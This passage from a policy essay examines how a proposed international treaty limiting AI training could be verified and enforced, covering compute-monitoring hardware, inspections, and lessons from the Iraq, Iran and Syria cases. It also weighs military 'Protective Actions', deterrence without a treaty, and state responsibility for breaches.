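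Researchers have made some progress on both kinds of device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for a box that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is about using the electric current feeding a chip to check what its owner says it is doing. Both are still at the research stage, and inspectors would need finished devices that hostile experts had tried hard to break.

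These studies and the draft treaties also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues set out to check projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A project running 5,000 H100s for three months would perform almost 40 times the computation that the November draft allows in a single training run. Checks that work for projects of that size could be too coarse for the treaty, in which case its inspectors would need either more precise instruments or more people on site.

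How soon the technology is ready depends mostly on when governments start paying to develop it. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and send its records to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Scher, one of Harack's co-authors, and his MIRI colleagues give a similar estimate of three to seven years in total. They expect chips secure enough to deter a capable government to take two to five years to develop, and hope that adding the technology to chips that inspectors already track would take another one or two.

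Work on verification has hardly begun in earnest. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of monitoring hardware in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls the field "tiny" and reports that almost nobody in mainland China works on verification for a treaty. This is a serious weakness, since Chinese officials would have to trust the devices. IFP recommends that the two governments use their new AI dialogue to prepare verification measures together.

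An agreement signed before that work is finished would depend on human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips and confirm that they are switched off, but would have more trouble confirming that a busy data centre was running only old models. The early years of a treaty might therefore leave many chips idle.

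### Routine visits and challenge inspections

The IAEA's nuclear inspections are the best guide to what routine checking would involve. Governments keep accounts of their nuclear material and send them to the agency, whose inspectors compare them with what they measure on site. Between visits, the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. A register of chips would work in much the same way, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for as well as count them.

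Routine inspections can miss anything a government does not declare. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice in the countries that accept it. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need similar access from the start.

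The OPCW has trained for challenge inspections and carried out thousands of routine visits to chemical plants. But by 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the rules. A government that demands an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows. It also risks facing a demand in return, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Governments would have the same worries under an AI treaty, so if the treaty relied on challenge inspections alone, they might never request one.

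Disagreement over the number of inspections can also limit what a treaty covers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, and that summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The November draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, more than either side proposed in 1963. If governments compromised as they did then, they would probably drop the research ban, which is the hardest part of the plan to check.

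The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, compared 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties and suggested a mixed system for AI with three layers of inspection. A mixture makes sense because frequent routine visits make an inspector's arrival seem ordinary, and a few surprise visits that need no accusation would let a worried government look at a site without starting a diplomatic crisis.

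### What went wrong in Iraq

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. It did this well for several years. It had few staff of its own, so it borrowed experts from governments, and it depended on American help, including flights by a U-2 spy plane.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had complained for years of spying, and the reports made the complaint much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had left the previous month, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq did not let inspectors back until November 2002, so for almost four years the outside world had little reliable information about its weapons. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded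 to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

The eavesdropping was only one cause of the breakdown, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before anyone proved the spying. But it discredited UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. The new commission's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return.

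Under the November draft, American and Chinese officials would work openly inside other countries' data centres, and their governments would receive everything the inspectorate found. This openness is an improvement on what happened in Iraq, but India or France might still reasonably ask why it should admit officials from two governments that spy on it. Baker and colleagues think that countries would more easily trust a third party to act in good faith, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence. One of their compromises is a national verification office that hires citizens of neutral countries to conduct interviews. Another compromise, under the November draft, would be to let American and Chinese inspectors check each other's sites and send international staff everywhere else.

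### Secrets, researchers and scattered chips

Companies and armed forces would object to showing foreigners their computers. The November draft requires a developer to give inspectors access to all the code and data before any training run that needs approval. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a leak would also undermine the treaty by spreading the better training methods that the research ban is meant to contain.

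The most promising reply comes from computer science. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. Baker and colleagues describe a physical version, in which the inspectors supply a small group of computers and the data's owner controls the room and everything that leaves it. The owner loads the confidential files, the computers run the agreed tests, and little more than "pass" or "fail" comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a related technique with Anthropic. This is harder between hostile governments, because each must be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the equipment. Cankaya lists moving confidential files into such a facility as one of the main unsolved problems.

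For military sites, the draft would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. The chemical convention has a similar practice called managed access, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. An AI inspector could accept covered equipment but would often need the computers left on. Until automatic monitoring is trustworthy, a government may have to either admit inspectors to a secret site or keep large AI clusters out of it, and moving the AI work elsewhere would often be easier.

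Checks on researchers would affect fewer people than checks on chips but would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 attend the leading conferences. Officials could plausibly keep track of the smaller groups, but they would be monitoring people whose work was legal when they did it. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

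A government could also reward researchers for staying out of banned work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to work on peaceful projects, which gave them a reason not to sell their skills abroad. Doing the same for AI researchers would cost much more per person because they earn far more, but it would be a less unpleasant way to keep in touch with them than surveillance.

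The draft also lets a researcher's government observe interviews to prevent misconduct. The drawback was clear in 2002 and 2003, when many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to inspectors without an official or a tape recorder present, and inspectors could not tell whether they were afraid. A lawyer chosen by the researcher would offer protection without a government official being present.

Chips that have already spread around the world are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone. Even the lower figure is more than 6,000 times the number that one owner could keep outside a monitored site. They argue that most of the world's AI chips are in fairly few large data centres, so inspectors could cover the majority quickly. Governments could then use sales records to trace the rest, and offer to buy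 them. Chips are also typically useful for only a few years, so the missing stock would lose much of its value if inspectors tracked every new chip. Uncertainty would therefore be greatest in the treaty's first years, when inspectors would also have the least experience and the poorest instruments.

### From a suspicion to a site visit

Suppose the November draft has been in force for two years, and Canada notices that a closed aluminium smelter in another member country is using electricity again. Satellite images show new cooling equipment. A former technician tells Canadian officials about long rows of AI chips, and the officials estimate that the building holds 10,000 H100s, which would draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

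Canada could first ask the host government for an explanation. The host would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. Canada could also skip this step and take its evidence straight to the Executive Council with a request for a challenge inspection. It would probably do so if it feared that a question would give the host time to empty the building.

The technical body would compare Canada's evidence with the register of declared sites, the sales records and anything the American and Chinese services chose to add. It might find an innocent explanation, such as a cryptocurrency mine, which also uses a lot of power but usually runs on different chips. The Council could then drop the matter, ask for more information or approve the visit, which requires both the United States and China to agree. The November draft sets deadlines of hours or days for nearly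 every other step but none for this decision, and negotiators should add one.

Once the Council calls for the inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. The chemical convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. While the inspectors wait, officials from a member state may watch the smelter and search people and vehicles that leave. Both Canada and the host must approve the inspectors, so the technical body would need a list of inspectors each country had accepted in advance. Otherwise the host could spend the 24 hours objecting to individual inspectors.

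The inspectors would know almost at once whether they were in a data centre, because server racks and their industrial cooling don't look like anything in a smelter. They would count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register. If they found 10,000 undeclared H100s, they would not need to prove that anyone had trained a model, since keeping so many chips at an undeclared site is itself a breach. Finding out what the chips had been used for would take longer and would probably depend on the machines' records and the staff.

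If Canada asked for an explanation first and the Council then took a day to decide, the inspectors would arrive about a week after Canada raised the alarm. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, so a banned training run there could finish before the host had to acknowledge Canada's question. On the same chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 19 months. The procedure is too slow to prevent every breach of the limit, but fast enough to interrupt a very large run if somebody notices the site in its first year.

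The inspectors would report to the Executive Council and leave out anything unrelated to the treaty. The United States and China would receive the full findings. Canada, which had found the site, would receive whatever the Council considered appropriate.

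## Who would enforce it

Enforcement means making a violator stop, or penalizing violations heavily enough to deter further ones. Treaty bodies employ inspectors and lawyers, so they are mostly equipped for verification, which establishes that somebody has broken the rules. Inspectors who found 10,000 undeclared chips in a smelter could count and report them, but could not make the owner hand them over. Only governments can send in the police, close a border, freeze bank accounts or bomb a building.

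The November 2025 draft keeps to this division. Its Executive Council could declare a breach and recommend penalties, but individual governments would have to impose most of them.

| Response, from mildest to harshest | Who would act | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a company's training run | Police and regulators in the host country | The government protects the company or runs the project |
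| Demand an explanation | Any party, then the Executive Council | The accused government gives an evasive answer |
| Declare a breach | The Executive Council | The United States or China disagrees |
| Cut off chips | Countries that make chips and chip-making equipment | The violator has enough already, smuggles them or makes its own |
| Impose sanctions | Individual states | Important trading partners refuse to join |
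| Order measures that bind every country | The UN Security Council | One of five permanent members vetoes them |
| Protective Actions, up to military force | Any party | The target could retaliate |

### From a police raid to a formal finding

Most breaches would probably come from companies, and their own government could deal with them fastest. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that discovers a training run above the limits must halt and report it, and the run may resume only if the Coalition Technical Body approves. Police could cut the power to a data centre in an afternoon without consulting another country. National enforcement works as long as the government wants the treaty to succeed. If the government is running the project itself, or protecting a company it regards as a national asset, the breach becomes a dispute between states.

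Article XI covers such disputes. Any party can complain about another, and must send the complaint to the accused government, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government has five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* warns that even five days may be too long for AI. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed sessions with experts and suggest a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, restrict the country's AI work, demand its chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

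A finding would presumably need both the American and the Chinese vote, like the Council's other active decisions, so either government could block a finding against itself or a friendly country. Article XI also sets no deadline for the ruling. Scher and colleagues kept the other deadlines short, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. A deadline for the ruling itself would give governments more reason to wait.

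A complainant that lost a vote in the Council would have few other ways to pursue the complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but a full case takes years, China does not accept the court's general jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s.

### Cutting off chips and trade

The most fitting penalty for breaking an AI treaty is losing access to AI chips. The September 2025 draft from *If Anyone Builds It* applies this penalty to non-parties from the start. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A few governments could impose the penalty quickly because few companies make advanced processors and the machines that print them.

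Cutting off chip sales to a violator would take effect slowly, because the violator would keep the chips it already had. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The restrictions have probably slowed Chinese companies but have not stopped them. An order to surrender existing chips would work much faster if the violator obeyed it, but a government that had just defied the treaty probably wouldn't.

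General sanctions are slower still. The Security Council first imposed them on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and it has tested five more bombs since. Sanctions work better on a government that depends on foreign trade and has a way to get them lifted, as Iran did before 2015.

### How enforcement against Iran went

The IAEA's board first found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in September 2005, after learning that it had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Over the next several years Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000. In 2015 it accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief. Enforcement eventually changed Iran's course, but it took almost ten years.

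| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2010 | Security Council | Impose the toughest sanctions so far | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board | Find Iran in breach again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
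| 26 September 2025 | Security Council | Delay their return by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | IAEA board | Demand full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA board | Order Iran to declare its enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The 2015 deal included a way around the veto, known as "snapback". Any country in the deal could notify the Security Council of a serious breach. Sanctions then returned unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not block this, because restoring sanctions required no new resolution.

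Snapback can restore a legal duty without a vote, but it can't make a great power carry out that duty. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China lost a vote on a six-month delay, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. But according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia's representative declared that there "has been no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions void.

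Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA had not asked either country to attack, and Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board needed a separate resolution to report the breach to the Security Council, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and did not adopt it until September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. By then the United States and Israel had started a second, much larger war, in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) judged new penalties unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. When the Council met on 27 October, the head of the IAEA was still asking Iran for access, according to Al-Monitor's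 *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants ended most inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants then known to be working, and that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The IAEA cannot say what happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for ten bombs. Iran's ambassador argues that the war makes safe inspections impossible. Further resolutions have not helped. Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections after the November 2025 resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran also had not declared its uranium five months after it was ordered to, an order covered in Dawn's *IAEA board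 passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

Such delays would be too long for an AI treaty. In the 15 months between the finding and the referral, 10,000 H100s could perform nearly four-fifths of the computation that went into Grok 4.

### How a veto ended the investigation in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The threat led Syria to give up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but Syria secretly kept some weapons. The Security Council had promised measures if Syria broke its commitments, but imposing them required another vote, which Russia could veto.

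At the time, the OPCW's inspectors could report that someone had used chemical weapons but not who had done it. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint UN–OPCW team to name the culprits. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard gas. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over the use of chemical weapons, although nine of the Council's 15 members voted for them.

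Russia then ended the investigation by vetoing three attempts to extend the team's mandate. The first veto came on 24 October 2017, two days before the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November, Russia vetoed a renewal that 11 members had voted for, and the next day it vetoed a 30-day extension that 12 members had voted for.

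OPCW members found another route in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify the culprits. The vote took place in a conference where no member has a veto. The staff later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and the conference suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The November 2025 draft has no such conference. If the United States or China blocked an inquiry, the other parties would have no other body to take the matter to.

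The OPCW could suspend Syria's voting rights, but only other states could do the country serious harm. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, without waiting for the joint team's conclusions. That strike evidently did not deter a chlorine attack in Douma a year later, after which the United States struck again, with Britain and France.

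### Protective Actions

Article XII of the November draft would give this kind of unilateral enforcement a legal framework. It is almost identical to Article XII of the September draft from *If Anyone Builds It*. Any party could act alone, without a vote in the Executive Council, if it had "credible evidence" that somebody was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty or was about to. The target could be a company, a party or a state that never joined. Permitted measures include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

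Under the draft treaty, except in an emergency, a government must try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the government may not use the treaty as a pretext to take territory or resources, change a regime or pursue wider military aims. It must publish a statement that explains the attack's purpose, identifies the targets and says what would make it stop. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the project has stopped, when the owner has given up or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker decides that the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

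Scher and colleagues admit that similar treaties usually don't state the threat of force. They state it because they think the agreement depends on it, and because a written rule can include limits that an unwritten one would lack. In its summary, MIRI adds that frightened states might attack anyway, so the other articles give them ways to resolve their fears without fighting. Both arguments are reasonable, but Article XII as written would allow too much.

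The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That would include a run of 2×10^24 FLOP, even though dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already existed by 2025 and none had caused humans to lose control of the world. The proportionality requirement should prevent an air strike over such a run, but the attacker would be the first to judge what is proportionate. Negotiators could set a much higher threshold for military force than for a police raid.

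The review after an attack is also weak. The Executive Council has to decide whether the attack was justified, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The September draft is better here because a majority of 15 members could condemn the attack, and the Council would have to report to the full conference.

The wars against Iran show how much the review would matter. The American strikes of June 2025 had a fairly narrow aim and lasted one night. The war that began in February 2026 opened with hundreds of strikes, some of which killed Iran's supreme leader. The reasons American officials gave for it included changing the regime and taking Iran's oil. Article XII would forbid a war with those aims, but it would let the United States veto any ruling that it had broken the article.

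Bombing could make the attack harder to end. The coalition would need inspectors to certify that an AI project had stopped, and a government under attack might refuse to admit them, as Iran has done. Negotiators could require the attacker to pause and guarantee safety for inspectors as soon as the target offered to let them in.

### Whether an attack would be legal

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article XII relies on the self-defence exception, on the grounds that superintelligence could develop so fast, and do so much harm, that states may have to act pre-emptively.

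Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A training run would probably fail this test. Its developers would not be attacking anybody, and if the system later killed people, that would probably be an accident. A run that takes months also leaves plenty of time for deliberation. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, so attitudes may have softened.

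A looser test is whether the threatened state would get another chance to defend itself. The United States has used this reasoning to justify strikes on terrorists, and it fits superintelligence well because, if MIRI is right, nobody could fight back once the system existed. But the attacker would still need evidence that a particular training run would produce a superintelligence, which nobody can reliably predict. The treaty's presumption substitutes for that evidence between parties, but it can't bind a state that never signed.

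Parties would also agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. The African Union's founding treaty offers a loose precedent, since it allows the union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can consent beforehand to an attack it later opposes, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

Security Council authorisation would be much safer legally. The Council can act against any "threat to the peace", even without an armed attack, and its orders bind states that have not joined the AI treaty. It could also borrow from snapback by authorising certain measures in advance. These would take effect if a neutral panel found a serious breach, unless the Council voted to stop them. The permanent members might agree to this for other countries but are very unlikely to accept it for themselves.

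### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty body. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. Every government knows this, they say, which should deter them all from trying. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

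Their ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to spoil a training run, then moves to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to physical attacks on the data centre or other assets. To keep a crisis from escalating out of control, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build large data centres away from cities, and let others inspect their projects. They would also track chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile states.

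Governments could adopt this strategy immediately, because nobody has to ratify it or trust a rival's word. It also lets countries keep developing AI as long as they don't seem close to dominance. Sabotage can work, too. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and later installed many more.

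Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so each side knows what would bring retaliation. But nobody knows which training run will lead to superintelligence, and progress may come from a better method that satellites can't see. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that states could not be confident of spotting the danger in time or of stopping it by sabotage. David Abecassis, who helped write the November draft, wrote the same year that MAIM would need clearer red lines and better monitoring.

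MAIM is also more dangerous than nuclear deterrence because it can require a government to attack first. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when everybody waits, but a government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes building superintelligence. If it waits too long, it may lose the chance, so it could respond to a false alarm and start a war. Analysts at RAND raised a similar concern about pressure to strike early. Faster AI research adds to this pressure by leaving governments less time to check their suspicions.

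A treaty would supply much of what MAIM lacks. The Strict Threshold would set the same red line for everyone, inspectors would see most large projects so that spies would not have to guess at them, and a complaint procedure would give the accused a chance to explain. But if a great power ignored all of this, the other parties would be left with roughly the threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

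### A small state outside the treaty

Suppose a small, wealthy country bought 20,000 H100s before the treaty took effect and never joined it. The country now announces a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would take nine to ten months on those chips. The run would pass the Strict Threshold after about 14 hours.

The country's police would not intervene, because the government approves of the project. Article XI wouldn't help either, since only parties have to answer complaints or admit inspectors. The coalition could start by offering what Scher and colleagues suggest: security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These would be valuable to a country that otherwise faced a ban on new chips.

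If the country refused, the United States and China could stop its chip imports, freeze its assets and press its trading partners to do the same. If both agreed, the Security Council might act quickly. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council imposed sanctions within four days. It authorised an attack on the Iraqi forces in November, and the bombing began in January. On the same timetable, the coalition would have about four months to spare before the training run ended.

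An attack on a data centre would also be easier than the one on Iran's enrichment plants, one of which lies deep inside a mountain. Twenty thousand H100s use about 14 megawatts before cooling, so losing the power supply would stop the run. The government could save a copy of the half-trained model, but the copy would be of little use without thousands of chips to finish training it. Destroying the chips would therefore set the project back for as long as the coalition kept new ones out.

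Enforcement is credible in this case because the site is visible, the run is long and the country can't retaliate very strongly. It would be less credible if the country hosted an important American military base or if Russia promised to defend it. A faster training method could also leave too little time to act. If the same result took a tenth of the computation, the run would finish in about a month, whereas in 1990 the Security Council took almost four months to authorise an attack.

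### A permanent member of the Security Council

Suppose China joins the treaty but later decides its scientists can control a superintelligence. It sends the foreign inspectors home and resumes large training runs.

Chinese regulators would not act against their own leaders. The Executive Council could not declare a breach and the Security Council could not order sanctions, because China would vote against both. That would rule out every formal step within a week.

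The United States and its allies could still stop selling China chips and chip-making equipment. But China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and it makes its own AI chips. It could also retaliate against wider sanctions. In 2025 it responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need for motors and weapons. The two governments agreed to a truce within months.

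A military attack on Chinese data centres could lead to nuclear war. The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme even before China had nuclear weapons. In 1963 American officials considered destroying it and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. The Soviet leaders showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

Covert sabotage would be more likely than bombing, and it might delay the project by weeks or months. But the Chinese government would expect it, and could spread the work over several sites and retaliate with sabotage of its own. The United States could also threaten to resume its own training runs. If MIRI is right about the risk, that would be a threat to help kill everyone, but it might still worry Chinese leaders who mainly wanted to get ahead.

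If the United States left, the others would be in an even weaker position. It has about five times as much of that computing power as China, and American companies design most of the world's AI chips. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could cut off chipmaking equipment, memory and processors, but all three rely on American military protection.

### Where the threats stop being credible

A state can deter an attack without a seat on the Security Council. North Korea has no seat and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul have discouraged any attack on its weapons programme. Enforcement against a state like that would depend on keeping chips out, which China could do better than anyone because it handles most of North Korea's trade. Threats to blockade or attack China or the United States would not be very credible.

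The drafters' main reply is that leaders who understand the danger will not want to build a superintelligence. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even a leader who did not understand the danger would hesitate if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear they would treat the attempt as a threat to their lives. If that leader's country went ahead anyway, the drafters would accept even a war to stop it.

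This argument makes some threats more believable than in an ordinary dispute. A president who expected a Chinese superintelligence to kill everyone might rationally accept a serious risk of nuclear war to prevent it. But China's leaders would have to believe that the president thought so, and if they misjudged this, or realized it too late, the result could be the war that the treaty was meant to avoid. The argument is also weakest if China is the violator, which is when the coalition needs it most, because China would no longer be one of the powers issuing the warning.

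Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement may leave too little time to respond to a violation. It lets countries keep their chips under supervision, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a banned run the same day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties instead destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would leave time for even slow sanctions to work, and for several changes of government. They decided against this option because people would lose the use of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would stop rogue states. That optimism is reasonable for the small state with 20,000 chips, but much harder to justify for the two countries that own most of the chips.

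## Who would be held responsible for a breach

One party may have a duty to prevent a breach, another may be to blame for it, and a third may have to pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up rents 5,000 chips, secretly trains a model above the Strict Threshold and loses control of it, and the model wrecks a hospital's computers. The government had a duty to prevent the run. The start-up's managers are to blame because they chose to break the law. If the start-up is bankrupt, the hospital may have to seek compensation from an insurer or the state.

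### When a state answers for a company

International law generally holds a state responsible for what its officials do, but not for everything its companies do. The usual reference is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Courts treat much of the articles' content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

Under these articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers, if the state directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted it. Owning or funding the company is not enough. A training run at a Chinese state-owned company or an American military contractor would therefore not automatically be an act of China or the United States. But a government that discovered the run and took the model for its army would probably become responsible for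 the breach. Iran did something similar in 1979, when its leaders endorsed militants' seizure of the American embassy and kept the hostages.

If the conduct is not the state's own, the state answers only for failing to prevent it. The usual standard is "due diligence", which means making the effort that could reasonably be expected, given what the government knew and could do. The International Court of Justice applied a duty of this kind in 2007 to the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The court found that Serbia had not controlled those forces closely enough for the genocide to be its own act, but that it had broken its duty to prevent genocide because its leaders had influence over the killers, knew of the danger and did nothing. Serbia owed no compensation, since nobody had shown that intervening would have averted the killing.

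Under an AI treaty, a government that ignored warnings about a secret laboratory would be in breach, but it could avoid paying compensation by arguing that the laboratory would have gone ahead even if it had acted.

Due diligence requires a state to enforce its laws as well as pass them. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill in Uruguay, the same court required "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcement. For AI, that would mean keeping a register of chips, inspecting data centres and following up tips. An international tribunal advised in 2011 that poor countries sponsoring deep-sea mining generally owe the same care as rich ones, because companies would otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest, which AI companies would also be tempted to do.

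Negotiators could set a stricter standard for breaches that are easy to detect. A government can count the chips in a declared data centre, so it could be held responsible for any excess there, however hard it had tried to comply. A due diligence standard is fairer for hidden chips, and would also protect governments that searched in good faith but missed the 120-day deadline in the November 2025 draft.

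States could also agree to pay for harm even when they are not at fault. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for banned AI models would give governments a financial reason to watch their companies, but it could not compensate anyone for human extinction, the disaster the drafters fear most.

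### Turning the treaty into national law

A treaty binds governments, so police usually need a national law before they can arrest anyone for doing what it bans. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must make the banned activities a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its own citizens anywhere. It must also help other parties with legal cases, and name a national authority to deal with them and the OPCW.

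Writing these laws can take years. The United States passed its law 18 months after the convention took effect, and about 25 years later, roughly two in five parties still lacked laws covering all the main requirements. An AI treaty should therefore come with a model law and require parties to pass it before the limits take effect.

A badly drafted law can also catch the wrong people. American prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. Numerical limits such as the Strict Threshold would help prevent this with AI, because they leave less room for argument about what the law covers.

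### Companies and the people who run them

An authority that licenses data centres could act before anything goes wrong by withdrawing permission on suspicion, without the proof a criminal court needs. That would stop a company with large declared sites and customers it wants to keep, but not a company that never applied for a licence.

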